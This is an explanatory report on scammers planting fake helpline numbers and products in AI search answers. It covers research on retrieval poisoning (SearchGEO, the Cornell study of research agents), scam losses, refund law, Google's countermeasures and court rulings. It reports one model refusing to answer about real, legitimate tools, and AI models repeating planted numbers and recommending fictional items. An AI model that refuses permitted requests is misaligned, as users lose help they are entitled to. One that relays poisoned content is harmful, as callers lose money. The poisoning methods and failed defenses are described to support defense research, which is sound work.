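The warning stopped all the attacks that used hidden text or misleading snippets, but those had rarely succeeded without it. It was less effective against false agreement between sources, where Gemini 3 Flash still recommended the product in 54.5% of cases. It didn't help Gemini at all in the cases with an authority and pages citing it. Requiring two or three independent sources may be of little use here, because three planted pages appear to meet that requirement.

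The software around a model also affects the results. Chen and colleagues ran the same three models inside OpenClaw, an AI assistant program, with settings close to its defaults. This lowered the overall rate for DeepSeek and MiniMax but raised it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's rate against a forged authority rose from 27.3% to 59.1%. The researchers did not identify which part of OpenClaw caused these changes.

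### From invented products to phone numbers

Planting a false phone number could be easier or harder than promoting an invented product. A model may discount a supplement it has no other record of, but a false number looks much like a real one and appears beside a real company's name. However, a false number is easier to check, because the company's own contact page can settle which number is correct, while no single page can establish which supplement is best. A system that always checked the contact page would catch most planted numbers. The Royal Caribbean answer displayed the real number and a false one together, which suggests that AI Mode doesn't always check.

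The study's results also differed sharply between tasks. In a smaller test, the researchers asked for an OpenClaw "skill", an add-on that lets the assistant do something new, and inserted three pages recommending one that doesn't exist. GPT-5.4-mini, which had resisted nearly every invented product, recommended the false skill in all ten cases and gave the command to install it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected it every time. But Claude also gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases without an attack, and in eight of them it rejected OpenClaw or its skills, which are real. A model's score on supplements and password managers is therefore a poor guide to how it would handle a question about an airline's helpline.

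SearchGEO also measured its success rates with a first search that always returned the false pages. If a real search engine returned them half the time and nothing else changed, the rates would be about half as high. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) criticizes earlier tests more generally for assuming that an altered page still reaches the model, without checking whether the search system would retrieve it and rank it highly enough.

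In another respect, the test may have been too easy on the models. Its hypothetical attacker had no access to real .gov or .edu sites, so the forged authoritative sources were on made-up domains. Real scammers have placed files on .gov and .edu sites. Those files might be more convincing, but Chen and colleagues did not test them.

The researchers connected Google's models to their own search tool rather than testing AI Overviews or AI Mode. Their setup lacked the spam filters and other checks that Google may apply before or after the model writes its answer. The OpenClaw result shows how much the system around a model can affect the results. The 31.4% therefore doesn't measure how often Google Search gives false answers about customer service.

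Companies have also released newer models since the test, though a newer model isn't necessarily safer against every attack. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better overall than the older Gemini 3 Flash, but worse when a forged authority came with pages citing it.

### Comments that reach research agents

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech studied whether someone could influence research agents' reports by adding a comment to a page that the agents already use. These agents run many searches on a question and write a long report with citations. The team did not assume that the agents would find the altered page. Search Engine Journal discusses the paper in *Google’s Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*.

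The team put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the web addresses they retrieved were on sites where users post the content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook. The agents often retrieved the same pages when the wording of a question changed. Two of the topics with the most overlap were canceling Comcast's Xfinity service and canceling an Amazon subscription, which people might also call customer service about.

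For each topic and agent, the researchers then chose the public page that the agent had retrieved most often. They intercepted the search results before the agent received them. Whenever the chosen page appeared on its own, they added about 13 words to its extract to promote something fictional. They left the results unchanged if the page didn't appear.

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports naming the fictional item, when retrieved | Reports naming it, all runs |
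|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The paper's abstract gives the success rate as 38% to 51% of reports but omits that this covers only the runs that retrieved the altered page. Across all runs, the rate was 22% to 37%, which better measures what the attacker achieves. These figures are still high for one short comment. However, the agents used GPT-4o-mini, a much older model than those in SearchGEO.

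When the agents received whole Reddit threads instead of short extracts, the researchers added a longer text of about 130 words to three threads per topic. The added text made up less than 4% of what the agents retrieved. The fictional item still appeared in 30% to 53% of the reports for which an agent had retrieved an altered thread, and in 18% to 31% of all reports.

Success also depended on the subject. A made-up roadside-assistance service got into most of the Co-STORM and STORM reports that could have included it, but a made-up cryptocurrency got into few or none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar company fits naturally into a discussion of alternatives to AAA, the American motoring club, while the model may be more skeptical of an unknown cryptocurrency. A fake helpline would probably fit just as naturally into a thread about how to contact an airline.

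After the researchers released a draft of the paper, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through the communities' pages. The team then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from posts in such communities. The altered results reached the agent in 99 runs, and 46 reports (10% of the total) recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

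The researchers only counted citations for Google's and OpenAI's research agents, because attacking them would have meant posting false content on the live web. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's agent. Gemini's reports included 19 citations of one YouTube video about canceling Xfinity. These counts show that Google's agent relies on pages where strangers can add text, but the researchers did not test whether it would repeat what strangers added.

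The experiment didn't test some obstacles that a real attacker would face. Moderators might delete the comment before a search engine indexed it, or the search engine might leave it out of the extract.

They examined several defenses. Software that looks for unnatural writing did little better than chance, and it tended to rate the planted text as more natural than real posts because the planted text was more fluent. It might do better against keyword-stuffed files like the one behind the false Royal Caribbean number. Comparing the finished reports didn't help either, because the attack changed only a sentence or two, leaving a report with the fictional item very similar to a clean one on the same question.

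Search Engine Journal lists screening by a language model among the defenses that failed, but the researchers estimated only how many extra model calls it would need. Checking every retrieved page would require 33% to 61% more calls. The paper doesn't give the share of planted texts the screening would catch, so it may still be worth the extra calls.

Blocking all sites with user-written content was the only defense that stopped the attack. Zhang and colleagues say that this makes the reports worse, although the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They argue that the score mostly reflects how well the model writes and could miss the loss of first-hand advice. Blocking these sites also wouldn't keep out a false helpline number in a PDF on a university's website.

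## What callers lose and who pays

People lose money to a planted number only when they call it and pay. US agencies and consumer groups publish figures for similar scams, but none of them counts losses that began with a search answer.

### Losses to people posing as companies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has the closest figures, which cover business impersonators. In the first three quarters of 2025, people reported losing $835 million to them, 30% more than a year earlier. A Bloomberg reporter who had called a false United Airlines number cited this figure, and Slashdot's *In 2025 Scammers Have Stolen $835M from Americans* repeated it under a headline that wrongly attributed the whole sum to fake customer-service numbers. The FTC's category also includes scammers who call, text or email people first.

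The same article says the scam "fooled" 396,227 Americans in those nine months. That figure is almost certainly the number of reports, and many people report a scam without having fallen for it. About four in five reports of impostors of all kinds involved no loss, and the median loss among the rest was $700, according to Quartz (2026).

The average loss is far higher. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's March testimony to Congress, gives over a million impostor reports and more than $3.5 billion in losses for 2025. If a fifth of those reports involved a loss, the average was about $17,500. A small number of people who lost their savings therefore account for most of the total. The $768 that Alex Rivlin agreed to pay for his shuttle would be a typical loss, but thousands of such losses would barely change the total.

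In June, the FTC (2026) reported nearly $1 billion in losses to business impersonators for 2025, up from $866 million in 2024. The rise was at most 15%, half the rate for the first nine months. Subtracting the nine-month figures from the annual ones shows that reported losses fell from about $224 million in the last quarter of 2024 to at most $165 million in the last quarter of 2025. But the FTC collected no reports during the government shutdown, which lasted for the first six weeks of that quarter, so the missing reports may entirely explain the apparent fall.

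The FTC said in its June release that some victims find impostors through search results, but it didn't say how many. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) ranks how frauds of all kinds began in reports that included a loss: a website or app (31%), social media (28%), a phone call (11%), email (10%) and text messages (7%). Someone who found a number on Google and called it could reasonably choose either "website or app" or "phone call", and both categories also include many unrelated scams.

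### What the FBI counts as AI related

In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center labeled 22,364 complaints as AI related, with losses of $893 million. The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. Investment scams accounted for $632 million (71%) of the losses. The report's examples describe criminals using AI to write messages, imitate voices or make fake videos, and none involves a search engine repeating a false phone number.

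Only 574 of the AI-related complaints, with losses of $19.5 million, were about people posing as technical or customer support. Some of these victims may have called a planted number, while others may have heard a cloned voice. A caller who didn't realize that AI had written the answer would have no reason to mention it, so that complaint would be among the 47,220 others about fake support. Losses from planted numbers could therefore be higher or lower than $19.5 million.

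Fake support of all kinds cost people who complained to the FBI $2.1 billion, or about $44,700 per complaint. Complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for $1.2 billion. Most callers whose stories are public paid by card and lost much less, so the FBI's total probably comes mainly from other frauds.

Adding the FBI's figures to the FTC's would count some losses twice, because the FBI's complaint center contributes to the FTC's database. Both agencies miss most victims. The FTC cites a study in which 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a Better Business Bureau or a government body. The FTC estimates that fraud of all kinds could have cost Americans as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, about 16 times what they reported. That ratio can't be applied to losses from fake customer-service numbers, because people are probably more likely to report losing their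 retirement savings than an $80 activation fee.

### Smaller losses in surveys

A survey can reach victims who never complained to anyone. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report*, published in October 2026, draws on a survey of 4,682 US adults in March and April. Of these, 17% had lost money to a digital scam or cyberattack, including 7% who got it back. The median loss was $235, including money later recovered.

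The survey also asked where people's most recent attack or scam attempt had begun. Email was the most common answer (29%), followed by text or messaging (18%), phone calls (11%) and social media (10%). Another 21% weren't sure. None of these categories is for search engines, so the survey has the same gap as the official figures.

The BBB (2026) reports an even lower median loss among consumers who submitted reports to its Scam Tracker: $93 in 2025, down from $130 the year before. About 40% of the 2025 reports included a loss. The medians differ partly because each organization hears from different people about a different mix of scams. None of these medians is a good estimate of how much people lose when they call a fake airline.

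All three organizations could learn more by asking victims whether they got the phone number from an ad, an ordinary search result, an AI answer or a voice assistant. Some victims wouldn't remember, as Marcia Hannon's case suggests, but even a rough breakdown would be more useful than the current totals.

### How people use AI answers

The number of victims also depends on whether people check AI answers. The Pew Research Center studied the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, people clicked a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

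The gap between 8% and 15% doesn't measure how many clicks the summaries prevented, because Google displays them more often for some kinds of search than for others. Google disputed the study's methods and said the searches in the sample were not representative. The data are also more than a year and a half old and predate the wide release of AI Mode.

The 1% figure is more relevant to planted phone numbers, but it doesn't measure trust. Someone who doesn't click may have believed the summary, ignored it or found the answer elsewhere on the page. Pew didn't study searches for phone numbers separately. Someone with a canceled flight might check more carefully than someone looking up an actor's age, or might be too rushed to check.

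In an August 2025 Pew survey, about half of the people who had seen AI summaries said they trusted them at least somewhat, but only 6% trusted them a lot. Doubt may not protect a caller, because calling seems like a sensible way to check a number. If the person who answers says "Swiss International Air Lines", the caller may take that as confirmation.

### Getting the money back

Whether victims get their money back depends heavily on how they paid. Consumer Reports gives these recovery rates for each victim's most recent scam:

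| Payment method | Victims who recovered their money |
|---|---|
| Credit card | 61% |
| Debit card | 45% |
| Bank transfer | 37% |
| Prepaid or gift card | 19% |
| Payment app, such as Zelle or Venmo | 15% |
| Cryptocurrency | 5% |

Only about 800 people in the survey had lost money, so some of these percentages are based on small groups. The table also combines payments that victims approved with payments that scammers made without the victims' knowledge, although US law treats the two very differently.

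A credit card charge can be hard to reverse if the victim was tricked into approving it. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability to $50 for unauthorized charges, but a caller who reads out the card number for an agreed payment has usually authorized the charge. Hannon had signed a form for her $4,500 charge, but American Express declined it before any money moved, so she never had to seek a refund.

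Such a caller may still have a case under the Fair Credit Billing Act, which lets cardholders dispute charges for goods or services they didn't receive as agreed. The caller must write to the card issuer within 60 days after it sends the first statement showing the charge. A fake agent who takes a fee and never changes the ticket has not delivered the service. The case is weaker if the agent books a real seat and adds a large fee, because the caller did receive something.

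Another federal rule lets cardholders raise complaints about a merchant with the card issuer. It generally applies only to purchases of more than $50 made in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home. Someone who paid a call center by phone may not know where it is, so they could have trouble meeting the location requirement.

Similar cases can end differently. American Express decided in favor of the Bloomberg reporter who had called the false United Airlines number. David Calder's bank refused to reverse his $12,137 charge because he had authorized it, and ConsumerAffairs describes his attempt to recover the money as long and difficult.

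When a dispute succeeds, the card issuer normally takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which then tries to collect it from the merchant. If the merchant has disappeared, its bank or payment processor may have to absorb the loss.

A charge the victim never approved is much easier to reverse. If a scammer keeps a credit card number and charges it again the next day, as apparently happened to Rivlin, the customer owes at most $50 for the unapproved charges, and many issuers waive even that. A debit card customer who still has the card owes nothing for charges made with a stolen number if they report them within 60 days after the bank sends the statement. But the money leaves the account immediately, and rent or other bills may come due while the bank investigates.

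Debit card users also have less protection when they approved the charge, because the federal rules for debit cards don't include the right to dispute an undelivered service. A bank may still be able to reverse the payment under the card network's rules.

Whether a customer can recover an electronic bank transfer depends mostly on who sent it. If scammers trick a customer into revealing a password and then move the money themselves, the federal rules known as Regulation E treat the transfer as unauthorized, and the bank must generally refund most or all of it if the customer reports it in time. If the customer sends the money, the transfer counts as authorized, even if a scammer tricked them into it. Regulation E generally doesn't cover wire transfers.

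This distinction can be hard to apply when a scammer has remote access to someone's phone, as in Dave Gaudreau's case in Canada. The bank's records may show only that the payment came from the customer's usual device. In the United States, the customer and the bank could then disagree about who made it.

Gift cards offer victims the least protection of the payments that airline impostors have requested. A person who buys a card and reads out its code has made a valid purchase from the store, and the scammer can spend the balance within minutes. The card's issuer may be able to freeze any remaining balance, but no federal rule requires it to replace money already spent. When scammers buy the card through a victim's account, however, the victim may get a refund. PayPal refunded the $500 that scammers had spent on an Apple gift card through Gaudreau's account.

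### Britain's reimbursement rules

Since October 2024, UK banks and payment companies have generally had to reimburse customers who are tricked into sending a bank transfer to a scammer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the scammer's bank each pay half, which gives the scammer's bank a financial reason to look for suspicious customers. US rules on transfers that customers authorize largely do not create that incentive.

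The victim's bank may deduct up to £100 from a claim. It can also refuse to pay if the customer was grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable. Calling a number that Google presented as an airline's would probably not count as gross negligence, though ignoring a specific warning from the bank might.

A British caller who transferred £2,000 to a fake airline agent's UK account would normally get most or all of it back, while an American who sent a similar transfer would have no comparable right to a refund. But Britain's refund rules don't cover card payments, gift cards or transfers to foreign accounts. Most of the callers in the documented cases paid by card, so such rules would have helped few of them.

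### Are refunds becoming rarer?

Banks can refund a customer even when no rule requires it. Michelle Couch-Friedman writes in The Points Guy that banks and card companies sometimes accept a loss because a long investigation would be expensive, but they do so less and less often.

Her observation rests on her own caseload, and she gives no numbers. People whose banks refund them promptly have little reason to contact her, so she sees a disproportionate share of refusals. Her cases could also have become harder to win because scammers now obtain signed authorization forms, even if the banks' attitude has not changed. The Consumer Reports recovery rates come from a single survey, so they can't show whether it has. That would take several years of banks' refund decisions, with separate figures for payments that customers had approved.

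Neither the US payment rules nor the British scheme requires a search company to contribute when it displays a planted number. Many Americans might favor such a requirement. Aspen Digital's *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), a summary by the survey's co-publisher, reports that 29% think the owners of online platforms have the main responsibility for stopping digital scams, while 16% chose individual consumers and 14% chose financial companies. But the question's examples were social media, messaging and sales platforms, so the answers don't show how people would judge a search engine.

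## What Google, website owners and companies have done

In May 2025, seventeen months before The Points Guy published its findings, Google said it had removed most fake airline helplines from its search results. It has since extended its written rules to AI answers and given website owners more advice on keeping spam off their pages. But it has published very little that would let outsiders check how well these measures work.

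### What Google claims to have achieved

In a company blog post on May 8, 2025, *How we're using AI to combat the latest scams*, Google managers Bawa and Parakh (2025) wrote that criminals were increasingly posing as airline customer service, and that Google had reduced these scams "by more than 80% in Search". They also wrote that better detection had enabled Google to catch 20 times as many scam pages.

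According to Google's accompanying report, *Fighting Scams on Search* (2025), the twentyfold increase took place over three years and refers to pages that Google catches before they reach Search. The 80% figure is the fall in "scam attacks on airline-related searches" after Google introduced special protections for them. Google doesn't define an attack or give the counts behind either figure. It also writes in one place that it blocks billions of "potentially scammy" results a day, and in another that it blocks hundreds of millions of harmful and scam-related results.

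A search engine can catch more scam pages and still let more through. If scammers published 20 times as many pages and Google still caught half, it would catch 20 times as many as before and also miss 20 times as many. The airline figure is more informative, at least if Google measured how often airline searches displayed a scam. In that case, the protections spared many travelers a call to a scammer. But the original number of scam results is unknown, so it is unclear how many the remaining fifth amounts to.

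Neither document mentions AI Overviews or AI Mode. In a February 2026 statement to WIRED, quoted in Moneywise's *AI search summaries can scam you without warning*, Google called its protections "highly effective at keeping scams out of AI Overviews" and said they show official support numbers "where possible". Google gave no figure, and even a system it could reasonably call highly effective might still show false numbers to many people.

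AI Overviews appeared on about 50% of Google searches in June 2025 and on more than 80% in October 2026, according to data from three search-marketing companies relayed in Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026). Grossman's estimate for 2026 was lower, at about half of searches. If the 80% figure is right and the error rate per answer stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised the number of false answers by about 60%.

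The 80% reduction may be real, and it doesn't conflict with what Michelle Couch-Friedman found in October 2026. Google could have blocked most of the known airline scams in ordinary results while scammers began reaching people through AI answers. To show that fake numbers are rare in AI answers, Google would have to publish the share of its AI answers to helpline questions that contain a number not owned by the company the user asked about. It has the search logs to estimate this but has not published an estimate.

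### From a rule to a penalty

Google's definition of spam used to cover attempts to deceive users or to manipulate its systems "into ranking content highly". The May 15, 2026 version adds attempts to manipulate AI responses. Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* shows the two wordings side by side. Planted numbers already broke the rules, so the new wording matters more to marketers who might have argued that a mention in an AI answer isn't a ranking.

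Google says its policies also apply to search results from its own properties. The spam page on Google.com that apparently supplied the false Expedia number therefore violated them just as a spam file on a university's website would.

Google enforces these rules mostly with automated systems that run constantly, including one called SpamBrain. Staff also review some sites and can impose a penalty called a manual action. In either case, the offending pages may rank lower or disappear from the results. A site that loses its ranking after an update to the automated systems may take months to recover, because the systems need time to detect that it complies, according to Google's documentation as reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026).

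Google can penalize pages and websites, but the scammer usually owns neither. When Google removes a false helpline PDF from its results, the scammer loses one free upload but still has the phone number and all the other copies. If Google demotes part of the university site hosting the PDF, genuine pages about courses and research rank lower too. In 2021 Google warned website owners that user-posted spam could lead to a manual action and less traffic, according to YouGov, which lists file uploaders among the weak points.

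Penalizing the host may be justified because only the host can fix the form or the stolen account. The threat of a penalty probably works on a shop or publisher that depends on search traffic. A university department has less to lose, and its staff may not know that the files exist. In Stivala and colleagues' study of clickbait PDFs, 97% of the warned sites later served new files.

Google already has a milder remedy for a related problem. When it applies its site reputation policy in the European Economic Area, it may treat outside material as separate from the main domain and let it rank on its own merits. The same approach could work well for planted files. A PDF about airline refunds planted on a university's site would no longer benefit from the university's reputation, and that reputation would be unaffected.

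Google could also block phone numbers it knows are fraudulent, whichever page they appear on. Scammers can replace a web page in minutes, but they need a working phone line, and Graphika traced one number back more than nine years. Google writes that its systems can recognize networks of deceptive websites that look legitimate individually, so it may already do something like this, though it doesn't mention phone numbers. Google would need to be careful, because a competitor could post a company's real number on spam pages to get it blocked.

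### Four spam updates in one year

Google's spam updates give outsiders some evidence of how actively it is enforcing its rules. Lily Ray, a consultant who helps companies recover from Google penalties, counted four in 2026, compared with one in all of 2025, in her October 2026 Search Engine Journal essay, *Prediction*. The 2026 updates began on March 24, June 24, August 18 and September 24, at intervals of 92, 55 and 37 days.

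The March spam update took less than a day, according to PureContent's *Google's March 2026 Spam Update Completes in Under 24 Hours* (2026), while September's took two weeks. When Search Engine Roundtable asked what share of searches the June update had affected, Google wouldn't answer (*Google June 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out*, 2026). It refused again in September.

At an event in Barcelona, Google said it was releasing updates more often because there was much more new content than before, and that it was using AI to catch more spam, according to the October 5 edition of Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026). More frequent updates may not reduce the amount of spam in search results if the amount of new spam is also growing.

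Ray also measured how Google's AI answers treat companies that promote themselves. She ran 100 searches about business software, a field in which many companies publish a "best of" list with their own product at the top. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that AI Overviews cited such lists 38% less than before, and that 83% of the Google AI answers that did cite one did not recommend its publisher. The sample is small and covers only one industry, and Rijo points out that Ray sells advice on these matters. Still, the result suggests that Google's systems can use a page without relying on its claims about its owner.

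That skill doesn't transfer easily to phone numbers. A software company is a poor judge of whether its own product is the best, but an airline is the best source for its own phone number. A system that discounted everything companies write about themselves would make planted numbers harder to catch.

### Advice to website owners

Google has advised website owners about this kind of abuse for years, and writes that preventing abuse is "usually not hard". *Prevent portions of your site from being abused by spam* (2021) recommended marking pages by new or untrusted users "noindex", which tells search engines to leave them out of their index. A later Google guide, *Prevent user-generated spam on your site and platform*, suggests lifting the restriction once a user has built up a reputation. It also recommends having a person approve suspicious posts, using tests to block automated sign-ups, and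 regularly searching the site for spam.

On October 26, 2026, the day before Couch-Friedman's article came out, Google expanded this guide to cover tools that let people publish shared pages, AI-generated content or small web apps. *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the additions. Google advises services to keep pages out of search by default if people are meant to reach them through a link someone sends them. It also advises owners to register their site with Search Console, where Google can alert them to security problems, and to watch for searches that don't fit the site's purpose.

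Web pages usually include the noindex instruction in their own code, but a PDF has no place for it. For a planted PDF, the server has to send the instruction with the file in an HTTP header, a method the new guidance mentions. A university could set the header once for the whole folder where a web form stores its attachments. Almost nobody would miss those files in search results, since an applicant's résumé shouldn't appear there anyway. Storing the attachments in a private folder would be better still.

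These measures won't stop an intruder who controls the server and can change its settings. They are also hard to apply to services designed to let the public post. If the Expedia number was on a Google Sites page, Google's advice would apply to its own product, but many people use Google Sites because they want the public to find their pages.

### Other ways to keep false numbers out

Most of the other proposals would change how AI answers get or display phone numbers. The table compares these proposals with measures that website owners and companies can take.

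| Remedy | What it would stop | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take numbers only from the company's own website | Numbers planted on any other site | Lookalike sites that the system mistakes for the company's | No number when the company's pages don't give one |
| Take numbers from a verified directory | Planted web pages | False edits and outdated entries | Constant checking with companies |
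| Withhold phone numbers from AI answers | Planted numbers in those answers | Ordinary results and ads | An extra step for every caller |
| Show the source's name beside the number | Calls by people who notice a mismatch | People in a hurry, lookalike names | A little screen space |
| Secure upload forms | New files on the repaired sites | Review sites, free hosting, video descriptions | Work for thousands of organizations |
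| Make the company's real number easy to find | Some of the searches that lead to scammers | Numbers already planted | Staff to answer the calls |

The first remedy would have been the most effective in the cases Couch-Friedman documented, because each false number came from a site unconnected to the company. In its 2025 report, Google tells users that a customer-service number has only one "official" source and that some businesses have no number. AI Mode would have given better answers about Expedia and Royal Caribbean if Google had applied that advice to it.

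The rule would also block some good numbers. In its audit, Seer Interactive checked numbers against the brands' service pages and couldn't find 36% of them, but some of those probably worked. In these cases, the system could link to the company's contact page instead of printing a number. Deciding which website belongs to the company would be harder, though for a large airline or bank this should rarely be in doubt.

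A directory avoids that problem only if someone keeps it accurate. Mike Blumenthal's test showed that volunteers could easily change a number on a Google listing, and Seer found that only 27% of the AI systems' numbers matched the brands' Google profiles. For a national helpline, a directory would need entries that only the company can edit.

Ray argued in a post quoted by Security Boulevard that AI Overviews shouldn't appear at all when a wrong answer could be dangerous, and she gave business phone numbers as an example. She suggested relying on Google Maps or the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts, instead. Google seems to be moving the other way. AI Overviews were appearing for many large brand names in the fall of 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Spam Update Impact, Google Not Paying Much For Your Content* (2026). Leaving AI Overviews out of these searches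 wouldn't have hidden the Rutgers files, which also ranked in the ordinary results.

Showing the source beside the number could help even though people in the Pew study clicked on a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of visits, because they can read the source's name without clicking. Many people would hesitate to call a cruise line on a number credited to a federal health office, though others might find a government source reassuring. Google is testing something similar in ads, where it adds the advertiser's name to the phone number, according to the October 6 edition of Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026). A voice assistant would have to read the source aloud before dialing.

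Companies could also reduce customers' need to search for support. Marcia Hannon turned to Google only after she couldn't get help through the airline's own phone number and chat. Phone staff are expensive, so companies have a reason to make calling difficult, but scammers have a strong incentive to answer immediately. A company with no phone support could at least say so prominently on its help page. These steps would not remove numbers that scammers have already planted.

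### What callers can check

Rules against caller ID spoofing don't help here. They are meant to stop criminals from disguising the number they call from, but in this scam the victim places the call, and the number belongs to the scammers who answer. Crowder points out in *How to Avoid Fake Phone Number Scams in AI Overviews* that Android's built-in protection against scam calls has the same limit. Browser warnings also do little if the victim never opens the scammer's page.

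Callers therefore have to do most of the checking before they dial:

- The safest sources are the back of a bank card, the company's app, and the company's website, reached by typing its address and not through an ad. Addresses that differ from the real one by a word or an ending are a common trick.
- If the company's own website gives no number, it may not have one. A number from anywhere else then deserves more suspicion, even if it is the only one on offer.
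- Searching for the number itself can expose a fake if it turns up under several companies' names, but only a page on the company's own site can confirm that it is genuine.
- Asking a chatbot whether the number is real is not a check, as Dave Gaudreau found out.
- It is better to save the numbers of one's bank and airline before a trip than to ask a voice assistant to find them in an emergency.

Crowder advises customers to hang up if the agent can't find them by name or username. An impostor may pretend to find the account, so it is better to ask the agent for a detail the customer hasn't given, such as the date of the flight. The customer has to ask this before reading out a reservation code, because the code may be enough to look up the booking on the airline's website.

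Callers have reason enough to hang up if they are asked for gift cards, one-time passcodes, access to their screen, or payment to a business with an unfamiliar name. Anyone who has already paid should immediately call their bank or card issuer on the number printed on the card. They can then report the search result to Google, which may protect others from the scam.

### Who is liable for a false number

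No court appears to have ruled on a phone number in an AI answer, and no regulator has announced action against Google over one. The OECD's incident monitor lists the problem in *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), but the monitor only keeps records. Courts have ruled on other false statements in AI answers, and they disagree about whose statements those are.

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that falsely linked two publishers to subscription scams. German courts had long treated search engines as intermediaries, which are liable only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. It issued an injunction backed by fines of up to €250,000 per violation, and Google plans to appeal.

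The court gave three reasons, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The AI Overviews had their own wording and structure. They also contained claims that appeared in none of the linked sources, which the court considered the most important reason. Finally, the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, since no other website had published those claims.

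Only the first of these clearly applies to a planted number. AI Mode stated the false Swiss number confidently in its own words. But the number came from someone else's page, so the main argument doesn't apply, and the airline could in principle sue whoever wrote that page, if it could find them. The court also noted that Google could have checked the AI Overviews against their sources, but a planted number would have matched its source.

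A Berlin court came to the opposite conclusion a few days later. A perfume company had complained that AI answers named its brands alongside cheaper imitations. The court treated the AI text as a new format for search results, in which the search engine does not make statements of its own. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* doubts this reasoning, because the provider chooses the model and decides how answers look. But the Berlin case is closer to that of a planted number than the Munich case is, since the AI had apparently summarized other websites with reasonable accuracy. Security Management reports that Google told Ars Technica that AI Overviews are "designed to reflect the information that exists on the web", a defense that also fits planted numbers, since they do exist on the web.

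Germany's Federal Court of Justice may settle part of this. Vetrugno mentions a related ruling from Hamm, based on unfair-competition law, that can go to that court.

In the United States, the main obstacle to holding Google liable is Section 230, a law under which online services are generally not liable as publishers of information that someone else provided. In the closest precedent, legitimate locksmiths sued Google and other search engines for displaying "scam" locksmiths on their maps. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the case in 2019. The locksmiths argued that the search engines had created their own content by turning addresses into map pins, but the court disagreed. It held that Section 230 protects the republication of "even false information", according to *D.C. Circuit Issues Sweeping Pro-Section 230 Opinion* (2019) on Eric Goldman's blog. The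 court added that this immunity "is not limitless", according to LexBlog.

The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that Section 230 doesn't protect a company whose AI makes accusations that aren't in its sources. This argument would help someone defamed by an AI answer, but would be less useful to someone who called a scam number that the model had copied correctly. The caller's lawyer might have a stronger case based on something the model added, such as a label that made the number look official, but would have to show that the label wasn't also on the scammer's page.

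US courts are only beginning to deal with such claims. On July 24, 2026, a court refused to dismiss activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false AI statements, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The court has not yet settled who is right.

A company finds it harder to deny responsibility when its own chatbot gives out wrong information about the company. Consumer NZ's *Google's AI told me a scam email was legit* recounts that a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. Gaudreau's case is closer to that one than to Hannon's, because he asked Meta's assistant about Meta's own phone number. Google was answering questions about other companies, and the Air Canada ruling doesn't settle who is responsible for those answers.
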